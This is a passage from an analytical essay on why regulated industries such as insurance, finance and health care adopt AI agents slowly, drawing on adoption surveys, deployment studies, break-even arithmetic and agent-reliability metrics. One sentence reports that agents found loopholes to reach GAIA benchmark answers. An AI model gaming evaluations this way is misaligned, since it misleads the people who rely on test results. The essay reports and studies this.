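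People are more likely to resist changing how they work when the change leaves them worse off and benefits someone else. David Atkin and colleagues (2017) gave football makers in Pakistan a cutting tool that wasted less material, but few used it. Cutters were paid by the piece and the tool slowed them down at first, so they earned less while their employers saved on material. When the researchers offered workers about a month's pay for showing they could use the tool, significantly more firms adopted it. The illustrative insurer would have the same problem if it paid bonuses for claims closed and then asked adjusters to slow down and look for errors.

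Senior adjusters have another reason to hold back, since each correction they make helps train a system that could replace them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that most experts will share their knowledge anyway, because each is paid for it now and can't stop competitors from doing the same. A union or professional body could change that by negotiating for its members collectively.

Some objections concern safety as well as jobs. In April 2024, nurses demonstrated outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco to demand safeguards on AI in patient care. They have an interest in protecting their jobs, but they also see errors that managers don't. The insurer would also find it hard to tell whether an adjuster who calls the agent unreliable is protecting a job or reporting a fault. Recording every overruled proposal and what later happened to the claim would help it find out.

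## Do regulated industries adopt agents more slowly, and are these costs the reason?

Regulated industries as a group do not use AI less than other industries. In official US figures, finance is well ahead of the average business, health care is slightly ahead and transport is behind. These figures count any use of AI, so a clinic whose billing clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a hospital whose agent files insurance requests. Agents are a small part of this use, and there is much less evidence about them.

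### Any use of AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses in rotation and publishes results every two weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. The table combines the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) with two other accounts of the same survey: Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the health-care consultancy Kent Applied.

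| Industry | Firms using AI | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | Spring 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Spring 2026 |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% | Spring 2026 |
| All businesses | 19.8% | Spring 2026 |
| Retail | about 14% | Spring 2026 |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Transport | under 10% | Winter 2025–26 |

Finance is far more regulated than retail and uses AI more than twice as often. Transport's low rate is similar to that of farming, construction and restaurants, which need much less permission. Adoption seems to be higher in industries where more of the work consists of reading, writing and calculating. Allen (2026) interprets the figures similarly in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Law firms are hard to judge because the survey groups them with consultants, engineers and advertising agencies under professional services,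 where nearly 40% of firms use AI.

Health care's lead in AI use is small and may be shrinking. In the survey covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health and social-assistance businesses used AI, against 24.6% of all businesses. The lead, averaged over twelve weeks of surveys, fell from 2.9 percentage points in the winter to 1.8 in the summer and early autumn. Nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

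By 1 November the two rates were almost equal, at 25.3% and 25.0%, but the survey question had changed. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that because of an executive order, the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October, with a note that SI was formerly called AI. The new wording may have changed some businesses' answers, so the two latest surveys aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

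An earlier change in the Census Bureau's wording mattered more. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". By that measure, 8.3% of health-care firms, 11.6% of finance firms and 23.2% of information firms used AI in 2025, according to TechTarget. The rates for health care and finance had more than doubled by spring 2026. Part of the increase came from wider use, but the new question also covers support work such as marketing and personnel. Much of the AI in hospitals and banks therefore probably has little to do with treating patients or assessing loans.

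Depth of AI use is modest in most industries. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a special Census supplement, which had a response rate of around 10%. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

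The gap between 69% and the Census Bureau's 20% comes mostly from who is counted. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Allen compares three surveys from late 2025, in which 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted some kind of AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI at more than half in September 2026, but its payment data come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are not representative of American businesses.

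Health care's position also changes when surveys ask workers rather than firms. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a Census survey from March 2026 in which about one in three health-care workers had used AI at work in the past week, compared with 41% of other workers. After adjustment for age, education, income and type of employment, the gap was 12.2 percentage points. The firm and worker results can both be true, because a clinic counts as a user if one office worker uses AI, while most of its staff may spend the day on their feet with patients.

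Europe's official statistics can't settle the question because Eurostat's business survey leaves out finance and health care. Spain's statistics office, INE, also notes the exclusion of finance in the heading of its table. In 2025, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, including more than 60% in information and communication and 40% in professional services, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. Transport lags in Finland, as it does in the United States. *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), from the Finnish statistics office, Tilastokeskus, reports that 36% of transport and storage firms used AI, compared with 55% of all firms and 32% in construction, the lowest share.

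In 2024, 75% of UK financial firms used AI, up from 58% two years before, according to *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Only 17% of the uses that firms described involved foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. The rest involved older machine learning, which banks have long used for jobs such as detecting fraud. These figures are two years old, and the two regulators are preparing new ones, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

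### How much deployed agents do alone

In finance, more than 80% of firms worldwide are adopting AI to some extent and 52% are "experimenting" with agentic AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). An experiment may be only a small trial, and the industry's most mature use of AI is software engineering, so many of these agents may be writing code rather than handling customers' money.

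*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides more detailed evidence. The study was done by teams from Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and was published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. From April to November 2025, the teams interviewed the engineers behind 20 agents, 14 in full use and 6 in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in use or in pilots.

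These agents served finance nearly as often as technology. Of 69 agents, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services such as personnel, with some counted in more than one field. Finance's real share could be lower, because a bank took part in the research and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks.

The agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a sequence its developers had set in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A little over half of the agents' users were the company's own employees. Developers said they start with employees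 because mistakes are less serious there and an expert is close by.

In the deployment condition, these choices keep the loss per error (L) small but accept a high review cost (h). Human checking was the main evaluation method for 74% of the teams. The interviews suggest that this cost is hard to avoid when mistakes take a long time to show up. Tests can check a coding agent's work in seconds, but the team behind the insurance-approval agent learns of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is delayed or somebody loses money.

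In a ranking of development challenges, 38% of practitioners put "core technical performance" first, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work. Another 17% put compliance first, and 3% put governance first. This is the best direct evidence for the view that the models' limits hold agents back.

The result has a serious weakness as evidence about regulated industries, because the researchers studied only agents that had reached a pilot. The survey would miss a project that a bank's lawyers stopped at the start. Suppose 100 firms try to build an agent, and rules or integration stop 50 of them before a pilot. If the other 50 answer as the practitioners did, 19 name technical performance as their main obstacle and 10 name compliance or governance. Rules or integration would then be the main obstacle for 60 of the 100 firms. The survey can't show how many projects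 ended before a pilot, so it can't show which obstacle is larger.

The respondents were also engineers, who work on reliability every day but rarely deal with regulators. Even so, teams in 5 of the 20 case studies said that connecting the agent to old systems, with their existing security and compliance requirements, had limited what it could do. The most capable models these teams used, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are well over a year old. Reliability might rank lower if the survey were repeated with today's models.

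### What other firms blame

Firms that don't use AI most often say it doesn't apply to them. The North Carolina Department of Commerce reports that 63% of the state's businesses with no plans to use AI gave this reason. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge, 22% privacy or security, 7% cost and 6% a shortage of skilled workers. Garcia Luna finds the same order nationally, with "does not apply" first and safety concerns and lack of knowledge at roughly 20% each.

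Larger firms in regulated industries give more specific answers. Health-care executives most often named system integration and data quality, at 30% each, according to HealthExec's *In the rush for AI gold*. The survey covered only 60 technology executives at large American firms, and PYMNTS's *60% of Healthcare Firms Use AI for Chatbots* reports that they were spread across finance, health care and media. If the three groups were equal, 30% of the health-care executives is six people. In their power-electronics study, Li and colleagues cite interviews in which engineering firms blamed slow adoption on security rules, regulation and old software rather than the models' ability. They also cite a survey of 1,000 senior executives in which 68% found it challenging to meet rules on where data must be kept.

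These answers are weak evidence about what holds a firm back. A manager who doubts an agent's work may find it easier to say that compliance won't allow it, since that ends the discussion without offending anyone. Conversely, an engineer may call an agent unreliable when the IT department never gave it the records it needed. A firm that has never tried an agent doesn't know what integration or review would cost, so it can hardly name those costs as the reason, and the 7% who do cite cost may not have asked for a price.

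A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, found that firms predicted their use of AI fairly accurately. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match the later results in their industries, so the reasons firms give for not adopting it also deserve caution.

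### Does a cheaper model bring more use?

Price is easier to study because researchers can compare what firms pay with how much they use. Anthropic estimates that a 10% lower cost goes with about 3% more use. At that rate, halving the price would raise use by about 23% and lower total spending by 38%. Cheaper tokens therefore can't explain why average token spending grew thirteenfold in eighteen months in one set of US payment records. Firms must have had other reasons to use more, such as better models or agents that read far more text for each task.

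Anthropic's estimate covers firms that already use its models and have paid for set-up, so the token bill is one of the few costs they have left. For the illustrative insurer, a 10% cut in the model's price would lower the total cost by only 0.3%. That is unlikely to change the insurer's decision, so the response to price in regulated work is probably weaker than 3%.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed reported that running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose time the agent saved, such as doctors and senior engineers. They therefore tested the most powerful models available to them and kept whichever worked best, and 17 of the 20 used closed commercial models. One exception was a team whose agent maintains computer infrastructure. The agent handled so much work that commercial models were too expensive, so the company adapted an open model and ran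 it on processors it already owned.

The price of models does not seem to be what stops most regulated firms from adopting agents. Their weak response to price doesn't show whether the obstacle is reliability or non-model costs, because either could cause it. For example, an insurer won't want an agent that misreads one policy in twenty, even at half the price.

### Use without the employer

Staff who use AI on their own avoid most of what their employer would have to pay, because they need no procurement panel, security review or link to the records system. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of American firms in the winter of 2025–26, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, or more than a fifth of those where staff used AI, the employer had not formally adopted it. The true share must be somewhat higher,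 because some firms had adopted AI that their workers did not use for tasks.

Some of these employers probably knew and didn't mind, particularly in very small firms. Allen notes that surveys from 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of AI use that managers or IT departments had not approved. He doubts that it still explains much of the difference between surveys, now that so many executives report using AI officially. Formal rules still lag behind use, at least in Finland, where 27% of firms had written guidance on AI in spring 2026, about half as many as used it.

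Doctors are the clearest case in a regulated profession. OpenEvidence, an American service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, is free to doctors who prove their credentials and earns its money from advertising. The company said in 2025 that more than 40% of US physicians used it daily. That is the company's own count, but it fits one result in the March 2026 survey of workers. Health-care workers used AI less than others for ten of the eleven activities, and more for one, medical care, where they led by 11 points after adjustment. (The survey did not define "medical care", so some respondents may have meant questions about their own health.)

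In England, hospital networks took four to ten months longer than planned just to sign contracts for chest-scan software that the government was paying for, while a doctor can start using AI on a phone the same afternoon. The difference suggests strong demand that institutions are slow to meet, and it is good evidence that non-model costs delay AI that gives advice.

Doctors' unapproved use of AI tools is weaker evidence about agents. A doctor who asks a question compares the answer with the patient and decides what to do, so a wrong answer often does no harm. The doctor reviews the answer without charging for it and carries the liability. An agent that renews prescriptions alone has to be right more often, and nobody can bring one into a hospital on a phone. Unapproved use also hides some costs. If a doctor types in a patient's details, the hospital may be responsible for a privacy breach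 that its security committee had no chance to prevent.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Costa argues that the obstacle is deployment, not model quality, but concedes that model quality may matter more for very small organisations with simple data and few compliance duties. If Costa is right, a better model should quickly lead to new use among small, lightly regulated firms, but to little among banks and hospitals.

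#### One model in two sectors

A vendor could sell the same agent to a retailer for refunds and to an insurer for small claims, then compare error rates and the time from contract to first use. If the agent is equally accurate for both but the insurer takes a year longer to start using it, the model isn't the cause of the delay. Vendors have these records, but none has published such a comparison.

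The survey of health-care workers comes closest to answering this question. For administrative tasks, 17.4% of health-care workers used AI, compared with 29.9% of other workers, and the adjusted gap was 16.1 points. Writing a letter or a schedule is about as hard for a model in a hospital as in an accountant's office, so limited model ability probably doesn't explain the gap. Privacy rules and blocked websites could explain it, but so could nurses having less paperwork that suits AI. The survey did not cover any of these possible causes, and only about 10% of the people approached responded.

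#### A better model against a new rule

In the illustrative insurer example, a better model and a rule change would affect insurers of different sizes. A model that cut the expected loss from errors from $4 to $2 a claim would lower the break-even volume from about 73,700 claims a year to about 60,900, so insurers between those sizes should start using the agent. A rule change that removed a one-year wait would lower the break-even volume from 100,000 to 73,700, and insurers between those sizes would start using it.

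MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes research on the first kind of change among software developers. Andrey Fradkin and co-authors studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between AI models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, users moved to it from the previous Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained users quickly and took few from other models, so they seem to have created new demand. Where a new model needs little set-up, better models bring more use within weeks. Many OpenRouter users still stayed with older models, perhaps because they had built their software around them. Pan and colleagues found the same problem in companies, where a new model can break a working agent and some teams run the old and new models side by side.

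Across American business as a whole, the share of firms using AI never rose by more than 1.1 percentage points from one survey to the next between November 2025 and early October 2026, although AI companies released several much stronger models in that time. We would expect this slow growth if organisations need time to adapt. But the survey records only whether a firm uses AI, so a bank that went from a chatbot to fifty agents would not change the figure.

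Some evidence from Europe supports the opposite view. In Finland the share of firms using AI rose by 17 percentage points in the year to spring 2026. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from the German statistics office Destatis, reports a rise from 26% to 37% in Germany in the year to 2026. The AI Act's main duties had not begun to apply, so looser rules can't explain these increases. Better models could, but software companies were also building AI into the office programs that firms already had, which removes much of the integration cost.

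No comparable study of a rule change seems to exist yet. The best opportunity for one is the US bank regulators' decision in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance on model risk and leave agents out of the new version. The Census Bureau found no significant change in finance firms' use of AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, but that period ended less than three weeks after the decision. Large banks would be the most useful firms to study, but asking only whether they use AI would reveal little, because most already do.

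#### Neighbouring places with different rules

EU countries share the AI Act, but in 2025 the share of firms using AI ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Wages are one likely cause of this eightfold difference, since an agent that saves an hour of work is worth much more in Denmark than in Romania. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of permission requirements, because the AI Act's main duties weren't in force and the survey omits the two industries where permission matters most.

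American states allow a sharper test, because several bar health insurers from letting an algorithm make the final decision to deny cover, while neighbouring states do not. Comparing whole states would confuse the effect of these laws with that of other differences between the states. A better design would compare approvals with denials within the same insurers, since the laws restrict only denials.

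Suppose that in a state without a law requiring people to decide denials, agents settle 40% of approvals and 10% of denials with no human decision, while in a neighboring state with such a law they settle 40% of approvals and no denials. The law then accounts for 10 points of the 40-point gap between approvals and denials in the second state. The other 30 points exist in both states and probably reflect how much more a wrong denial costs the insurer. Insurers don't publish these shares, but the twelve states piloting a tool to assess how insurers use AI could ask for them.

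## If models keep improving, do the other costs fall too?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through high-stakes work over decades, at the pace organisations and laws can change. Dwarkesh Patel thinks organisations would adopt agents almost immediately if the agents could do what a new employee does. Most non-model costs will outlast the current models if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but if Patel is right, many of those costs exist only because today's models can't do the job properly.

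### The case for slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes their list of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most of these systems use simple statistical methods that are decades old, although much stronger ones exist. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety concerns, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it will meet. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, had a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis.

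They also argue that developers can't rush the learning that comes from use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy rules restrict what it can share, so each hospital may have to do some of this learning on its own.

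In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a machine-learning conference keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan expects the argument to hold unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that build ever better successors. Narayanan thinks no model release will remove the barriers of reliability, integration, unwritten professional knowledge and regulation. Narayanan expects organisations to remove them gradually over a couple of decades, and thinks they would do so even if models stopped improving.

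Narayanan adds that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without people, and doing high-stakes work. The illustrative claims agent still needs people, since an adjuster confirms each decision. Waymo's cars do high-stakes work without people, but they aren't general-purpose.

Reliability is an odd item on this list because it depends largely on the model and AI companies can work on it. Patel would call unreliability a missing ability.

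### The comparison with a new employee

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, borrows a question from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants can start work straight away if new technology takes so long to fit into the economy. Patel expects AI with human-like abilities to be even easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy would know what it was getting with the next. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would pay trillions for tokens that did the same work. AI companies earn far less than that, and Patel concludes that their models can't do the work.

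Patel thinks models lack the ability to learn on the job. One example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. When an AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this, Patel answered that it isn't worth training a model separately for every such task in every laboratory, whereas a person picks the task up while working.

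On this view, the illustrative insurer's $1.5 million set-up cost is a sign that the agent lacks some ability. Adjusters take 30 minutes per claim, so 100,000 claims a year require about 26 people. If it costs $10,000 to train a new adjuster, training all 26 costs $260,000. If an agent could learn the job as they do for the same $260,000, it would break even at about 30,200 claims a year instead of 73,700.

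The comparison leaves out how much institutions have already done to accommodate human employees. A new adjuster gets a login under existing rules, can apply for a state licence, and comes under the insurer's existing professional liability policy. An agent has none of this, however able it is. Licensed professions can be slow to admit capable immigrants too. A doctor who trained abroad often has to repeat years of training before an American state grants a full licence.

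The low revenue of AI companies fits both explanations. A hospital buys few tokens whether it can't get an agent past its committees or the agent isn't good enough.

Tests at an organisation that needs no regulator's approval give Patel better support. Epoch AI, a research group, tried models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to people. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six models in a later test, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Regulation does not explain that result. But a model that does two thirds of a task could still save an employee time if the rest is easy to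 spot and finish.

### Patel's new forecast

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Fast progress in mathematics was a major reason the forecast moved earlier. A computer can check a proof, and AI researchers can likewise measure whether a change makes training more efficient, so Patel expects AI research to speed up in the same way.

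In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, Patel still holds that today's models are not more useful because they lack basic learning abilities. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but it can't work as Patel's video editor. The new forecast therefore changes when the missing abilities are expected, but not the explanation for why firms deploy few agents today.

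The forecast describes the kind of break that Narayanan makes an exception for. Even so, Narayanan doubts that self-improving AI would transform the economy quickly, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new drug, for instance, still needs clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. Others expect the abilities themselves to take longer to arrive. Researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

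The forecast matters more to an insurer if gains in checkable work carry over to work that is hard to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied both kinds of work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving fast on tasks that software can score but were weaker on work that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

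Claims handling involves both kinds of task, since software can easily check the arithmetic of a payout but not whether a denial was right.

### Cheaper models and better models

A new model can change both the price of computation and the quality of the work, and these affect the illustrative insurer very differently. The table shows the effect of changing one or more of the insurer's costs while everything else stays the same.

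| Change | Margin per claim | Fixed cost a year | Break-even, claims a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.50 | $700,000 | 73,700 |
| Free computation | $10.00 | $700,000 | 70,000 |
| Half the expected loss from errors | $11.50 | $700,000 | 60,900 |
| Half the review time | $12.50 | $700,000 | 56,000 |
| Half the errors and half the review time | $14.50 | $700,000 | 48,300 |
| Half the one-off cost | $9.50 | $450,000 | 47,400 |
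| All three halved | $14.50 | $450,000 | 31,000 |

Making computation free would lower the break-even volume by 5%, while halving the other three costs would lower it by 58%. Few insurers would therefore change their minds about using the agent if models only got cheaper, but if better models halved the other costs, insurers with less than half the volume now required could use it.

Halving the one-off cost lowers the break-even point slightly more than halving both errors and review time. But it saves the insurer a fixed $250,000 a year, while halving errors and review time saves $5 a claim. Above 50,000 claims a year, halving errors and review time therefore adds more to profit.

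Better models often cost more per token. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, which is less than its predecessor but well above the $3 in the earlier claims example. A ten-step claim that reads 165,000 tokens would cost $1.32 instead of $0.50. The extra 82 cents is worth paying if the better model cuts the share of claims with errors after review from 1% to below 0.8%, or if it shortens the adjuster's check by 75 seconds. For simple claims, the better model may do neither. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judge that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

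The halved figures also depend on reviewers staying alert. Before review, the agent makes errors in 3.5% of claims, and adjusters catch about 71% of them. Suppose a better model halves the errors, but adjusters catch only 43% because they rarely see one. About 1% of claims would still end up wrong, as before, and the only gain would be shorter checks. The break-even volume would then be 56,000 instead of 48,300.

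The gain is also smaller where a statute fixes the amount of review. If review stays at $6 while errors and the one-off cost halve, the insurer breaks even at about 39,100 claims.

### Work that better models can take over

Connecting software is largely programming, which is what AI agents do best. Celal Ziftci and colleagues at Google (2025) studied 39 code migrations, in which developers update old code to work with new systems. An AI system wrote about three quarters of the 595 code changes, and the three developers involved estimated that it halved the time needed. Airbnb reported in 2025 that it had used a language model to migrate nearly 3,500 test files in six weeks, a job it had expected to take a year and a half by hand. Morgan Stanley, a regulated bank, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that a tool that turns old code into plain-English specifications had saved its developers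 280,000 hours.

These are companies' own estimates, and developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's agents are far better than the tools in that trial, but the trial is still a reason to prefer measured hours to developers' recollections. The companies also controlled the code they were changing, and Airbnb could rerun its tests to see whether the new files worked. A hospital that buys its radiology and records systems from different suppliers doesn't control their code and can't check changes in this way.

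But programming is only part of integration. Narayanan suggests that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work even before AI, and that the rest was working out what to build and making sure it worked for the customer. If the same share applied to the illustrative insurer, making programming free would cut its set-up cost from $1.5 million to $1 million and its break-even volume to about 56,100. Agents would also have to take over some of the meetings, tests and security reviews to halve the set-up cost.

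An agent that could operate any program through its screen would need far fewer connectors. On WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, success rose from 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. An agent that fails one attempt in four could copy a policy number out of an old system, a task where mistakes are easy to notice, but an insurer would not let it release payments. Websites are also more uniform than forty-year-old insurance software.

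Compliance work involves a great deal of writing, which generative AI can speed up. Merck and the consultancy McKinsey reported in 2025 that it cut the time needed for a first draft of a clinical study report, which drugmakers write for regulators, from about 180 hours to 80. Makers of medical agents write similar files, but better drafting can't supply the evidence in them. A language model could have helped write up the LumineticsCore eye-test trial faster, but the trial would still have had to find 900 patients.

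Regulators can use the same tools to review applications. When the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first trial of AI-assisted review in May 2025, a senior reviewer said the software did in minutes some tasks that used to take three days. This is one person's account of some tasks, and it doesn't show how long approvals take. If drafting an application costs less, companies may file more of them and lengthen the queue again.

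### Costs that wait for people and laws

Some delays involve little work that a model could do. The three English hospital networks that researchers studied closely took a combined 12 months from signing contracts to first using their chest-scan tools. Software that installed itself on the day of signing would have saved those 12 months, but the networks would still have started a combined 17 months late because buying the tools was slow. An agent could summarise the bids, but a committee that meets once a month would still take a month to approve them.

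Courts are slower still. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and a hearing on whether other applicants can stay in the case is set for March 2027. Vendors replace their models many times in four years. Until appeal courts have ruled on a few such cases, deployers and vendors have to guess how they would divide a loss, and a more accurate model doesn't remove that uncertainty.

Legislatures decide which acts are reserved for people, and they can quickly loosen or tighten these rules. In 2026 Utah waived its prescribing rules for one agent, while seven states restricted automated denials of health cover. Better agents could encourage more waivers, because patients lose more from a ban when the agent is good. They could also alarm the professions whose work they threaten, which might lead more states to pass restrictions.

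Patel's comparison with hiring is weakest where the law bars an agent from doing the work. If AI matched the best doctors in 2030, a hospital could probably skip much of the integration and testing that agents need now, but it still couldn't let an agent prescribe until the state changed its law or granted a waiver. The comparison is much stronger in household insurance, where an insurer can already let software settle many claims.

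### Reliability is not the same as accuracy

Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time. One solves the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can give it those tasks and do the rest itself. The other has a 30% chance of failing on any task, so the company has to check everything. An ordinary benchmark gives both the same score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to measure the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Narayanan is also a co-author, so the work comes from one side of the dispute.

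They take four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Run each task five times; compare results, actions and cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reword the instructions, make tools fail, change data formats |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is wrong? | Ask how confident it is and compare the answer with the result |
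| Safety | How much harm do its mistakes do? | Count broken rules, such as a wrong refund, and rate their severity |

For consistency of results, the score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent in the 70% example would score 1 and the second 0.16. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide the damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes great harm in the other 1%.

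Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models were tested on the GAIA benchmark and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the agents, but reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

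Reliability scores have risen slowly partly because they start high, which leaves them less room to rise than accuracy scores. They start high because inaccurate agents can still be very consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of results, more than most of the others, because it kept failing the same tasks. The least reliable agent fell 0.31 short of a perfect reliability score, and the most reliable fell 0.13 short, less than half as much.

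Models have improved on some measures more than others, and the differences matter to an insurer. The newest models break fewer rules, and their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right, but they are much weaker at telling which of their answers are wrong. The researchers paired successes with failures and counted how often the agent had been more confident in the success. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54, and the best score was 0.75.

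Higher accuracy lowers the insurer's losses from errors, but the insurer can safely review fewer claims only if it can tell which ones need review. Confidence scores would barely help adjusters choose which claims to skip if they were as uninformative as the most accurate agent's. The insurer would then have to choose on some other basis, such as claim size.

Inconsistent results also raise a legal problem. A consistency score of 0.85, about the level of the best agents, means that between 16% and 23% of tasks have mixed results over five runs. Two customers with identical claims could get different answers, which a state examiner might treat as unfair. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, and paying the right amount is a large part of a claims agent's job.

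The study is limited to two benchmarks, one of them with only 26 usable tasks, and one software set-up for each. It used an AI judge for safety and included no GPT-6 model or Claude Fable. The researchers also had to close several loopholes through which agents could find GAIA's answers and correct a formula that had scored every task with mixed results as zero.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a reason to expect reliability to improve along with capability. METR measures a software task by how long it takes a human expert, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. These two lengths have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects the same for task lengths at higher success rates.

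Time horizons at different success rates can grow at similar speeds and still be far apart. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% figure as about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, so neither number is precise. An insurer that wants 99% of its claims right can't rely on the 50% or 80% figure. If METR's curve for Opus 4.6 held at 99% success, it would correspond to tasks that take a person about nine seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. The nine-second estimate is probably unreliable, but it does show that the headline 50% figure is a poor guide to regulated work.

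### How better models can raise costs

Better agents take on longer tasks, which have more steps that can go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it will get 90% of ten-step claims right and 72% of 33-step claims. To get 99% of the 33-step claims right, it would have to fail on no more than about three steps in 10,000.

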